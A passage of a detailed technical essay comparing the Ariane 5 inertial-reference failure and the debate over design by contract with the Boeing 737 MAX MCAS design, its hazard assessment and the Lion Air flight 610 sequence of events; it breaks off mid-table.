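Garlington also saw drawbacks to contracts. Writing and reviewing them takes time from other safety work. If engineers test with checks and then remove them, the program's timing changes, so the tests may miss faults that depend on timing. He had also documented Ada compilers that produced correct code with exceptions enabled and incorrect code with them suppressed. Testing the system both with and without the checks would address this, but engineers struggle to test such systems completely even once. He preferred testing the whole system together, which he thought would have revealed the BH fault without any contract.

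### Was the assumption already documented?

Robert Eachus, an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, raised a different objection in posts to Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. In *Papers on the Ariane-5 crash and Design by Contract*, Eachus (1997) argues that the assumption about BH was already written down. By his account, the development tools had warned that the conversion could fail, several layers of management had debated the warning, and there were "pages and pages" about conversions from floating-point numbers to integers. But no one had the task of comparing Ariane 5's specification with that of the Ariane 4 guidance software. Eachus guesses that one engineer with that task would have found the problem.

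In a later post, Eachus compares the reuse of the SRI to putting the engine-control chip from a 1993 Audi into a 1997 model. The chip fits the socket, but the engine might run, fail to run or burn out. He says the project had planned to test the old software against Ariane 5's requirements, but cancelled the test rig because it was late and too expensive, and never reviewed the requirements instead.

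These posts show what Eachus argued, but they are poor evidence of what happened on the project. He says that five of the seven variables at risk were protected, but the Board says four. The reasons the Board gives for leaving out the real SRIs include neither cost nor delay. In *Trust but verify*, Eachus (1997) says that the Board found no testing, simulation or independent review at all, but the Board describes rigorous equipment tests, numerous flight simulations and reviews at every level. It criticises them for not covering the right conditions.

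Meyer replied to Eachus that the condition had not been part of the software. The Board's evidence is closer to Meyer's view, since it found no justification in the source code and no operating limits in the specification. But the evidence favours Eachus on the missing comparison with Ariane 5's trajectory, which matters more than where the project kept its documentation.

### How the authors replied

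Jézéquel answered Garlington on a web page that collects reactions to the article. He said that contracts are neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent such a failure, and that the article had only tried to interest readers in the idea. He wrote that it is necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. He added that preconditions, although written in the code, belong to the specification because tools can extract them.

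Meyer (1997), in *Critique of Ariane 5 paper (finally!)*, called it "silly" to suggest that only contracts could have found the fault. Once people know about a bug, he wrote, they can usually think of many methods that might have caught it. Jézéquel and Meyer therefore gave up any claim that contracts were necessary. But in a reply on Jézéquel's page, Meyer still maintained that systematic use of contracts would probably have prevented the crash, though he accepted that nobody could prove it. He had a commercial interest as president of the company that sold Eiffel tools.

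Other contributors to the page accepted the principle but were less sure that applying it would have prevented the failure. Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, agreed that interfaces should state complete requirements, but was not convinced that Eiffel would have saved the rocket, because no language can force people to do things right. Wes Groleau, a software engineer at Hughes, thought that writing down the chosen design's restrictions "might" have prevented the failure, but that "probably would have" was too strong. Robert White, who worked on embedded systems, said that the aerospace industry already passed requirements down from the system to the software, reviewed the design against them and tested the result. He thought the project had not fully followed this practice.

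In a 1998 note from the University of Bielefeld, Peter Ladkin compares the arguments and takes a position between the two sides. He agrees with much of Garlington's criticism but considers written range assumptions a basic part of good practice. He suggests a language in which a programmer who leaves an error unhandled must state "No Handler", so that safety reviewers can inspect every such statement. On Ariane, this would have given outside reviewers a short list containing BH and the other two unprotected variables. Ladkin concedes that inspectors could still skim over it.

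### What a precondition would have changed

The case for checking preconditions in flight is the weakest. In Eiffel, a violated precondition raises an exception, and any exception shut down the SRI, so both units would still have stopped. A cautious limit could even have stopped them sooner. In the invented example, the largest BH on Ariane 4 is 12,800. If the precondition had set that as the maximum, Ariane 5 would have violated it about 18 seconds after lift-off and lost its SRIs more than 10 seconds earlier than it did without the check.

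An in-flight check would have helped only if the program responded safely to a violation. It could have capped BH, as it did with the vertical bias, or stopped the alignment calculation while the rest of the SRI kept working. Neither response requires a contract, although writing one might have led someone to ask what the SRI should do when BH was too large.

Checking a precondition during testing would have added little. The processor already detected the overflow, so any test that pushed BH past the 16-bit limit would have shut down the SRI even without a precondition. The project had no such test. A precondition with a lower maximum could have given an earlier warning, but only in a test where BH came close to the limit.

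That leaves the precondition as documentation. Jézéquel and Meyer say that reviewers would have found that the Ariane 5 software calling the routine did not meet the routine's condition. But the conversion and the alignment code around it both came from Ariane 4, almost unchanged. A reviewer who compared the call with the precondition would have seen the same code as before. The difference was in how the rocket moved, so someone would have had to turn the condition on BH into a condition on the flight:

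1. The conversion accepts scaled values of BH from −32,768 to 32,767.
2. Alignment continues for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so BH must stay within that range for the whole period.
3. Engineers use the formula for BH to work out which motions of the rocket keep it there, and write the result into the SRI's specification as an operating limit.
4. Someone who has Ariane 5's trajectory compares it with that limit.

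In a passage that Eachus quotes, Jézéquel says that the constraint would have spread outwards to the boundary of the SRI and become a condition on where the unit could be reused. Eachus replied that the Ariane 4 team had already done this. If so, the condition was left out of the specification, because the Board found no such limit there.

The first step follows from the data type. The next two need the analysis that, according to the Board, nobody had done, and the last needs the data that the partners had left out of the specification. A precondition inside the SRI's code would not have supplied either the analysis or the data. A contract for the whole SRI might have prompted someone to look for them, because an operating limit on horizontal velocity would have made it obvious that the specification lacked Ariane 5's velocity. A reviewer could have asked for that figure without knowing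 anything about BH. Groleau's "might" therefore seems a better estimate than "probably".

A realistic test would have needed less foresight, because a real SRI fed the predicted flight with alignment running would have shut down even if no engineer had heard of BH. A proven limit covers more than a test, though, because it applies to every flight that stays within it, including those the engineers didn't choose to run.

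### Static analysis and the ranges it needs

Static analysis examines a program without running it. One form, abstract interpretation, replaces exact values with larger sets that are easier to calculate with, such as "any number from 0 to 40". If no value in the set can cause an error, no run of the program will produce one. Otherwise, the tool raises an alarm, which may be false because the set can include values that never occur.

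*Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation* (Bouissou, Conquet et al., 2009) traces the use of this method on Ariane. The French research institute INRIA developed an analyser called IABC in about 1993 to find errors such as overflows and divisions by zero. Its developers later scaled it up for Ariane 5's Ada software, and Polyspace Technologies turned it into a commercial product. MathWorks, which now sells the product, describes in *EADS Ensures Launch Vehicle Dependability* how a launcher manufacturer used it on 100,000 lines of Ada code, including code from subcontractors. Ariane 5's SRI software also came from a supplier.

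MathWorks quotes a description of the tool as "exhaustive". Bouissou and colleagues say more cautiously that it provided good help and that the space company Astrium still used it for all its critical software in 2009. But it raised so many false alarms about floating-point arithmetic that engineers had to switch off its check for floating-point overflow. They abandoned a plan to use it on the safety software of the ATV, a European spacecraft, for the same reason. Converting BH to an integer is a different operation from the one they stopped checking, but a tool that cannot track the range of a floating-point number will have trouble proving that the number fits into 16 bits.

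Newer tools did better. Bouissou and colleagues tried the analyser ASTRÉE on a C version of the ATV software, because ASTRÉE could not read Ada. It found several bugs, including incorrect numerical protections. The team then added some missing protections and "known facts", which are statements the tool accepts without proof. After that, it raised no false alarms and analysed the 8,000 lines of control code in two and a half minutes.

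The results depend on how engineers describe the operating environment. Bouissou and colleagues note that each project must define its own acceptable input values and maximum running time. They also used another tool, FLUCTUAT, to analyse a filter that smooths acceleration readings. The analysis showed that for inputs between −10 and 10, the output stays between about −14.07 and 14.07. If a new vehicle produced inputs five times as large, the output could reach about 70, and the proof would not cover those inputs.

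Proving the BH conversion safe would require the scale factor, the value of BH at lift-off, the range of motion the SRI senses during flight, and how long alignment continues. In the invented example, an analyser given that BH grows as 8*t*² for at most 40 seconds can calculate that BH stays between 0 and 12,800, which proves the conversion safe on Ariane 4. With Ariane 5's 40*t*², the upper bound rises to 64,000 and the analyser raises an alarm. Without the 40-second limit, it raises an alarm for both rockets.

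Without a trajectory as input, the tool would have put BH on a list of possible overflows. The SRI's engineers had already made such a list by hand, with BH among its seven variables. They would have faced the same choice again, to add protection or to declare that BH stays small. If they made that declaration in the tool's input, the next project could find it and rerun the analysis with new figures. But if the Ariane 5 engineers had kept the Ariane 4 range, the tool would have reported no problem.

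## What was MCAS, and how did it change on its way to the 737 MAX?

Boeing changed MCAS repeatedly, whereas the Ariane 5 project put old software into a new rocket almost unchanged. Boeing had used one version on a military tanker and designed another for rare high-speed manoeuvres on the 737 MAX. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, it extended the 737 MAX version to low speeds. MCAS could then move the tail about four times as far, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

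### Larger engines on a low aircraft

In 2011, Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320 and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 Next Generation (NG). The 737 sits low because it dates from 1967, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews loaded luggage by hand. The NG's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches (43 cm), so Boeing mounted the larger ones higher and farther forward.

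The NTSB reports that Boeing's tests and analysis during preliminary design showed that the new engines and their casings, called nacelles, pushed the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (AOA) and a middling Mach number (its speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The NTSB describes this as an effect of the engines and nacelles themselves, while the House Committee attributes it to engine thrust. The NTSB's explanation fits the design of MCAS better, because MCAS used AOA, airspeed, Mach number, pitch rate and flap position, but not engine thrust.

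The push mattered because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rules on how an aircraft must feel to its pilots. A pilot raises the nose by pulling back on the control column, which must resist enough as the aircraft nears its limits. One test is the wind-up turn, a banked turn that the pilot keeps tightening. When pilots flew it at high speed in the MAX, the resistance decreased as they pulled. A pilot could then easily pull too far and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the angle of attack is too high. The *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) notes that airliners do not normally fly in these conditions, but the rules still cover them.

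Boeing first considered vortex generators, small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS.

People often describe MCAS as a system for preventing stalls, as Air Force Magazine does. The FAA describes its purpose more narrowly, as giving the control column the required feel, but MCAS did this by moving the whole horizontal tail.

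### The parts MCAS used

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the tail of the aircraft. On the 737 MAX, it pivots as a whole through about 17 degrees. Its angle sets the aircraft's trim, the balance that lets the aircraft hold its pitch without any force on the control column. The column moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces at the back of the stabilizer. Pilots use the elevators for immediate control, then adjust the stabilizer so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing the column. An electric motor moves the stabilizer in response to commands from switches on the pilots' control wheels or from the flight-control computers.

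The NG already had a speed trim system that moved the stabilizer automatically in manual flight. It lowered the nose when the aircraft flew slower than its trimmed speed and raised it when the aircraft flew faster. Boeing built MCAS as an extension of this system. At a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot was pulling the nose up, so the pilot had to pull harder on the column to hold the same attitude.

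On other 737s, pulling the column back cuts off any nose-down trim command. This safeguard would have stopped MCAS from working, because pilots pull back in exactly the manoeuvres MCAS was meant for. Boeing therefore disabled the cutout whenever MCAS was active.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team that the FAA convened after the crashes, considered MCAS a new use of the stabilizer in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). In a passage that the House Committee quotes, the team says that MCAS changed the feel of the column instead of trimming the aircraft. The team thought a special FAA review of this use would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. Feel and trim are not quite so distinct, since speed trim is also partly meant to give pilots a noticeable push or pull. But unlike MCAS, speed trim could not keep lowering the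 nose while the pilot was pulling the column back.

The aircraft has two AOA sensors, one on each side of the nose. Inside each sensor, two devices separately measure the angle of the same vane. One supplies the stall warning, and the other supplies the air data unit on that side, which passes the reading to the flight-control computer. Because both devices measure the same vane, comparing them cannot reveal that it is bent.

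When the air data unit detects an electrical fault, such as a broken wire, it stops marking the data as valid. A bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor still produces a normal electrical signal, so the unit passes on a wrong angle as valid. The FAA calls this "valid erroneous" data. Le Lann drew the same distinction between silence and wrong values for Ariane's redundant units.

The left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft that crashed had earlier flown on a 737-900ER, an NG model. On the MAX, a false reading from the same part could cause MCAS to make a large movement of the tail.

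### The control logic as delivered

The version of MCAS on the aircraft that crashed worked as follows:

1. The aircraft had to be flying with its flaps fully retracted and its autopilot off.
2. The flight-control computer in charge read the angle of attack from the sensor on its own side. The left computer took charge when the aircraft was powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight.
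3. If the reading exceeded a threshold that depended on the Mach number, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. The distance depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number, up to a maximum of 2.5 degrees.
4. Once the reading fell far enough below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its original position.
5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their trim switches, which also reset MCAS. If the reading was still too high 5 seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again.

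Pilots could also stop MCAS altogether with the cutout switches between their seats, which disconnect the trim motor.

At 0.27 degrees per second, a movement of 2.5 degrees takes about 9 seconds. This matches the first nose-down movements on the two accident flights, which, according to the NTSB, lasted 10 and 9 seconds. The speed trim system uses the same rate, but only with the flaps down. With the flaps up, the 737's other electric trim commands move the stabilizer more slowly.

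When the sensor is correct, MCAS lowers the nose, the angle of attack falls, and MCAS moves the stabilizer back. If the sensor reads 20 degrees too high, as it did on the Lion Air flight, lowering the nose may never bring the reading below the threshold, in which case MCAS does not move the stabilizer back.

The 2.5-degree maximum also applied to each command separately, with no limit on the total. In a hypothetical case where a pilot reverses only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabilizer is 1 degree out of trim after the first cycle and 2 degrees out after the second, and the third command takes it to 4.5 degrees. Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully reverse each movement, which would have kept the stabilizer from ever being more than 2.5 degrees out.

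### MCAS on the tanker

Before the MAX, Boeing had put a system called MCAS on the KC-46A Pegasus, a US Air Force refuelling tanker developed from the 767 airliner. Boeing had considered a similar system for the 767 itself in the 1980s, but vortex generators were enough. According to Air Force Magazine, the tanker needs MCAS because its weight and balance change as it moves fuel between tanks and transfers it to other aircraft. On the MAX, MCAS instead compensated for the effects of the engines.

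The tanker's MCAS had several protections that the MAX's lacked, though some are better documented than others. The Air Force told Air Force Magazine that the tanker's system has two sensors and compares their readings. The House Committee says that both measure the angle of attack, but Boeing has declined to specify which inputs the system uses. Whatever the second input is, the comparison lets the system detect when one reading is wrong.

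The Air Force also said the tanker's MCAS disengages when the pilot moves the control column. Quartz, citing The Wall Street Journal, quotes an Air Force procurement chief as saying "when the pilot grabs the stick, the pilot is completely in control." On the MAX, MCAS stayed active when pilots pulled back on the column.

The sources are less precise about how far the tanker's MCAS can move the stabilizer. CNN (2019) and the House Committee both report that it has limited power to push the nose down, but neither gives a figure to compare with the MAX's. The committee adds that the system moves the stabilizer only once per activation.

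Boeing objected to the comparison. It told CNN that it had designed the two versions differently partly because the aircraft differ in size. aeroTELEGRAPH reports that the tanker has a more advanced flight-control computer, which makes it easier to compare sensors.

The objection has some force about the column. MCAS on the MAX had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing could not have made it switch off whenever the pilot pulled, though it could perhaps have made it switch off when the pull was unusually strong. The objection is much weaker for the sensors, because the MAX already had two AOA sensors and Boeing's redesign after the crashes compares them.

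It is unclear how much of the tanker's MCAS Boeing reused. The House Committee quotes the Joint Authorities Technical Review as finding "important differences in function and implementation" between the tanker and 737 MAX versions. This suggests that Boeing reused the idea and the name more than the software. Boeing did not carry over the sensor comparison or the pilots' ability to override MCAS with the control column.

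### The high-speed version for the MAX

The first version of MCAS for the MAX was much more limited than the one Boeing delivered. The House Committee reports that it worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force exceeded their thresholds.

G-force measures how heavy the people on board feel. It is 1 g in steady level flight and 1/cos *φ* in a level turn, where *φ* is the bank angle, so a 60-degree bank produces 2 g. A wind-up turn combines a high g-force with a high angle of attack, but an airliner on a normal flight stays close to 1 g. This version would therefore almost never have activated with passengers on board.

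Boeing described this version to the FAA in 2012. Insurance Journal (2020), citing a timeline by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, reports that a technical presentation that May had 482 slides and only two lines about MCAS. Those lines described MCAS as a minor modification to an existing system, active only at higher speeds. The description of its speed range was accurate until 2016.

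Boeing also considered a separate warning light for MCAS, which appears in a November 2012 design memo, but later decided to use the speed trim system's existing failure light instead. A separate light would have made pilots aware that MCAS existed, but it was meant to indicate that MCAS had failed to activate. It would not have warned them that MCAS was acting on a false reading.

### The extension to low speeds

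During flight tests, pilots then found that the MAX also did not handle well as it approached a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, senior leaders of the MAX programme approved a redesign that let MCAS work at those speeds too. The House Committee found that one of those leaders, the chief project engineer, did not know that MCAS relied on a single AOA sensor or could activate repeatedly.

MCAS could now move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees per command at low Mach numbers, about 15% of its full travel. This limit decreased with speed to 0.65 degrees at high Mach numbers, barely above the original 0.6 degrees.

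MCAS had to move the stabilizer farther because, as the FAA explains, control surfaces are less effective at low speed. For a given angle and air density, the force on a tail surface grows roughly with the square of airspeed. At half the speed, the same movement produces a quarter of the force, so the stabilizer has to move four times as far to produce the same force. Four times 0.6 degrees is 2.4 degrees, close to the new limit. This is only a rough illustration, because the force MCAS needs also changes with speed.

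By this reasoning, 2.5 degrees at low speed is no more severe than 0.6 degrees at high speed, as long as the speed stays low. But if the aircraft doubles its speed while the stabilizer stays where MCAS put it, the 2.5 degrees produces about four times the force, as much as 10 degrees would have produced at the original speed.

It is less clear whether the MAX needed MCAS at low speed to meet the rules. The FAA says the aircraft could not comply without MCAS, partly because of how the control column feels near a stall. But it also reports extensive tests after the crashes to confirm that the basic stall characteristics comply with or without MCAS. MCAS may therefore have been needed more for the force on the column than for how the aircraft behaves in a stall.

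### How one sensor became enough

The g-force condition would have kept MCAS off just when Boeing now wanted it to act, because the g-force stays near 1 g when an aircraft slows towards a stall with its wings level. The NTSB's description of the delivered version does not include this condition. MCAS needed only a high AOA reading when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

The old g-force condition also protected against faulty AOA sensors, whether or not anyone intended it to. A sensor that read too high in ordinary flight could not activate MCAS by itself, because the g-force would still be normal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sensor reads far too high on 1 flight in 100,000 and that the g-force passes its threshold on 1 flight in 10,000. If the two are independent, both happen on only 1 flight in a billion. Without the g-force condition, the false reading alone can activate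 MCAS, on 1 flight in 100,000.

In contract terms, the early version could guarantee that one false AOA reading would not move the stabilizer in ordinary flight, but only because of the g-force condition. When Boeing removed that condition, it needed another protection, such as comparing readings from the two AOA sensors.

In December 2015, three months before the redesign, a Boeing engineer who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or whether some check existed. The timing suggests that MCAS already relied on one sensor before March 2016, and that the redesign made this reliance much more dangerous.

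In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, Boeing staff again discussed faulty readings. According to the House Committee, one employee said that MCAS would shut down immediately if the AOA data were faulty. That may have been true of electrical faults that the air data unit could detect, but it was wrong for a bent or miscalibrated sensor. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had considered repeated activation from a faulty sensor and concluded that pilots could manage it.

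The House Committee cites a news analysis of FAA data that found at least 216 reports since 2004 of AOA sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. The count does not give a failure rate, because it does not include the number of flights the sensors made. MCAS alternated between the two sensors, so if one stayed faulty, MCAS would still use it on about every other flight. Boeing's hazard assessment, which assumed that pilots would respond correctly, did not rate MCAS as dangerous enough to need a second sensor.

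In its covering letter, the Joint Authorities Technical Review says MCAS went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". It asks whether poor communication helped hide the consequences of designing software for high-speed turns and then modifying it for low speeds.

The table compares the delivered MCAS with the tanker's version, the 737 NG and the MAX's early version.

| Feature | Earlier design | MAX as delivered | Status |
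|---|---|---|---|
| Speed trim system | 737 NG: moves the stabilizer when speed changes | Same function | Carried over |
| AOA sensors | 737 NG: one on each side | Same type of sensor | Carried over |
| Limit at high speed | Early MAX: 0.6 degrees | 0.65 degrees | Almost unchanged |
| Sensors MCAS uses | Tanker: two, compared | One, alternating by flight | Changed |
| When the pilot pulls the column | Tanker: MCAS disengages | MCAS stays active | Changed |
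| Column cutout of nose-down trim | 737 NG: always available | Disabled while MCAS acts | Changed |
| Conditions on flight motion | Early MAX: high AOA and high g-force | High AOA only | Changed |
| Operation at low speed | Early MAX: none | Up to 2.5 degrees per command | New |

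## What did Boeing's safety assessment assume about pilots, and how did pilots respond?

Boeing relied on pilots rather than a second AOA sensor to deal with false MCAS activations. It expected them to notice the movement, trim the aircraft back and, if necessary, switch off the trim motor. False AOA readings later triggered MCAS on three flights. None of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and two of the flights ended in crashes.

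### Hazard grades

A functional hazard assessment lists the ways an aircraft function can fail and grades each failure by its effects. Engineers then write a system safety assessment to show that each failure is rare enough for its grade. The table gives the usual grades and the conventional limits for airliners.

| Grade | Effects | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
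| Major | Less control, less redundancy or a heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The number of sensors a design needs can depend on the grade. Suppose an AOA sensor reads far too high once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure). If one such reading can trigger MCAS, the design just meets the limit for a major failure, but its failure rate is 100 times the limit for a hazardous one. If MCAS acts only when two independent sensors agree, both have to read too high at once, which happens about once in 10 billion hours and meets every limit in the table.

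Boeing rated a failure of MCAS to activate when needed as minor. It rated false activation as "hazardous" in a wind-up turn, the tightening turn for which it had first designed MCAS, but as "major", a less severe rating, in normal flight. The NTSB found that the major rating covered a false command that moved the stabilizer as far as MCAS could move it.

### What Boeing expected pilots to do

The NTSB lists four assumptions behind these grades:

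1. Pilots readily recognize a movement they did not command, and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it does not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. Pilots follow the emergency procedures that they have learned by heart.

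Boeing used these assumptions for the flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The expectation that pilots would re-trim immediately came from an FAA flight-testing guide, which assumes that heavy control forces never last long because the pilot trims them away.

Boeing based the major grade on these assumptions. It expected a pilot to notice a false MCAS command because the trim wheel turned, the flight path changed or the control column became heavier. The pilot could then return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim switches. If the movement continued, the pilot would recognize it as a runaway stabilizer, a known failure in which the stabilizer keeps moving without a command. The procedure for that failure is to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, set the cutout switches and trim by hand. If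 the pilots did all this, the failure would only add to their workload.

In contract terms, "no worse than major" was a guarantee that depended on an assumption about how pilots would respond. No component of the aircraft could ensure that response, so Boeing had to support the assumption with evidence about pilots.

A false MCAS command was also harder to recognize than a runaway stabilizer, because MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts with pauses between them. Pilots of 737s had often seen the trim wheel turn without their command, because the speed trim system turns it in normal flight.

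The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing also expected the MAX to replace the older 737 NG and its pilots to have NG experience. Boeing used this expectation to justify exceptions from newer rules, including the one on cockpit alerts, arguing that differences between the two models might confuse pilots. But some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and some new pilots, including the first officer of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, went straight to the MAX.

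### How far the stabilizer moves in four seconds

FAA guidance often allows a pilot 1 second to recognize a failure and 3 seconds to react. The FAA wrote this guidance for test flights, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to use it as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in those 4 seconds it would move 1.08 degrees. Boeing expected pilots to overcome that without difficulty.

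A separate rule requires the aircraft to remain controllable when it is out of trim. Boeing tested this by moving the stabilizer for 3 seconds at 0.2 degrees per second, the normal electric trim rate with the flaps up. The aircraft passed with the resulting 0.6 degrees of movement. Boeing did not use the faster MCAS rate, although a false MCAS command could move the stabilizer at that rate.

| Case | Rate (degrees per second) | Time | Movement |
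|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-trim test | 0.2 | 3 s | 0.6 degrees |
| Same time at the MCAS rate | 0.27 | 3 s | 0.81 degrees |
| Assumed pilot response | 0.27 | 4 s | 1.08 degrees |
| Pilot responds after 10 s | 0.27 | 10 s | 2.5 degrees (the limit) |

In the last case, the stabilizer ends up more than four times as far out of trim as in the test.

How quickly the pilot responded mattered much less for the early version of MCAS, which could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. At 0.27 degrees per second, it would have stopped by itself after 2.2 seconds, before the pilot was assumed to respond, and left the airplane no further out of trim than in the test. After Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees in 2016, a single activation could move the stabilizer much further if the pilot was slow, so the unchanged 4-second assumption mattered more.

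The arithmetic also covers only one activation. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated false activations and, according to the House Committee, judged them no worse than one. That judgement assumed pilots would fully reverse each movement. In June 2016 a Boeing engineer noted in an email that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not think this was otherwise a safety issue. After the first crash, Indonesian investigators tested repeated activations in a simulator and found that after two with no correction, the control column became too heavy to move.

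### The one-in-a-thousand credit

A failure graded hazardous may occur at most once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing applied a looser limit to the system because aircraft rarely fly in the conditions concerned. It assumed a probability of 1 in 1,000 for being in that part of the flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres an aircraft can fly), so the system had to meet only 1 in 10,000 (1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000).

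The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from the FAA's flight-test guide, where, in the team's view, it is meant to help choose which conditions to fly when testing an aircraft's handling. The team said that using the figure to meet a failure-probability requirement was not standard industry practice.

The multiplication also requires the failure and the flight condition to be independent, which they are not if MCAS itself pushes the aircraft out of normal flight, as it did on both accident flights. By the conventional limits, the credit made the requirement for the hazardous failure ten times looser than that for a major one. The requirement for normal flight was then the stricter of the two, and the classification of the failure there as major depended on the pilots.

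### The simulator tests

Boeing checked its assumptions with pilots in an engineering simulator. According to the NTSB, engineers moved the stabilizer at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have. The trim wheel turned, the control column took more force to move, and the instruments showed the nose going down. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause.

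But besides triggering MCAS, a false AOA reading sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also distorts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, so the alerts IAS DISAGREE (for indicated airspeed) and ALT DISAGREE appear. The simulator tests included none of these effects, so the pilots had only one problem to diagnose, and all the cues they saw were consistent with it.

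A false AOA reading caused similar warnings on the older 737 and the MAX, but it could trigger MCAS only on the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews respond to such a reading and had not formally validated them. It also found that Boeing had not fully assessed the crew's workload once MCAS was added.

When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the same grades. In 2019, the review team tried Boeing's engineering simulator and noticed that its hand-operated trim wheel did not reproduce the forces pilots feel on the real aircraft, so the simulator could not show how hard it might be to re-trim with the motor switched off.

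The House Committee found an email of 1 November 2012 in which a Boeing engineer described an early test of how two pilots dealt with a stabilizer runaway during a simulated wind-up turn. One pilot, working with a colleague, reacted in about 4 seconds. The other took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the grade from hazardous to catastrophic, assuming that not all pilots would recognize the problem quickly enough.

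Boeing kept the "hazardous" grade because it was counting on training and teamwork. In six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, it repeated the finding, gave 4 seconds as the typical reaction time, and warned that pilots who took more than 10 seconds could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding.

The committee describes this as a test of false MCAS activation, but the simulated failure may have been more severe than what MCAS could cause at the time. Boeing called the failure "stabilizer runaways to pilot reaction" in its documents, which suggests that the stabilizer kept moving until the pilot stopped it. The early MCAS would have stopped at 0.6 degrees. The test is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous that version was, but good evidence that 4 seconds was not an upper limit on pilots' reaction time, since even a pilot in a simulator test could need more than twice as long.

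### Lion Air's flight of the day before

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew from Denpasar to Jakarta in the aircraft that crashed the next morning. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted and continued for the whole flight, and the left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes.

After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The NTSB reports that the crew trimmed it back up, then did so several more times before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he moved the switches back to normal, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned the motor off again.

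The crew went through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer. They trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta, where the captain reported the alerts to an engineer.

This crew eventually did what Boeing had assumed pilots would do, but they needed several activations to work out what was happening. The NTSB counts their response among the three that did not match the assumptions.

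### Lion Air flight 610

The next crew had the same sensor error, which was now about 21 degrees. The times below come from *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway. Within about half a minute of lift-off, the first officer had called out that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain asked for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond. Before MCAS first acted, the crew told air traffic control that they had a flight control problem.

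MCAS first activated 1 minute 53 seconds after lift-off, when the flaps were fully retracted. It trimmed the nose down for about 10 seconds, and the trim reading fell from 6.1 to 3.8 units, where one unit is one degree of stabilizer movement. After 8 seconds the captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, and after 11 seconds the crew began trimming nose-up. The aircraft then descended at up to 3,570 feet per minute and lost about 600 feet.

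Extending the flaps stopped MCAS. The crew kept them extended for more than two minutes, then retracted them without any discussion on the voice recorder. During this time the captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. The first officer needed over a minute to find it and started reading it 10 seconds before MCAS began again.

Over the next five and a half minutes MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the crew trimmed the nose back up. According to KNKT's timings, they started after 1 to 6 seconds, with an average of about 4. That average is almost exactly what Boeing had assumed, but by then the crew had come to expect the movement. They never used the cutout switches.

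Meanwhile, the first officer was reading a checklist for the wrong problem and answering heading instructions from air traffic control. At one point he was so busy that the controller had to call the flight twice more before he replied.

About 10 minutes after lift-off, the captain asked the first officer to fly and began talking to the controller. The trim reading was 5.4 units when MCAS next activated.

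| Time after lift-off | MCAS trims nose-down | First officer trims nose-up | Lowest trim reading | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min 20 s | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 units | Not given |
| 10 min 35 s | 3 s | 5 s in total | 2.9 units | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 10 min 47 s | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb (37 kg) |
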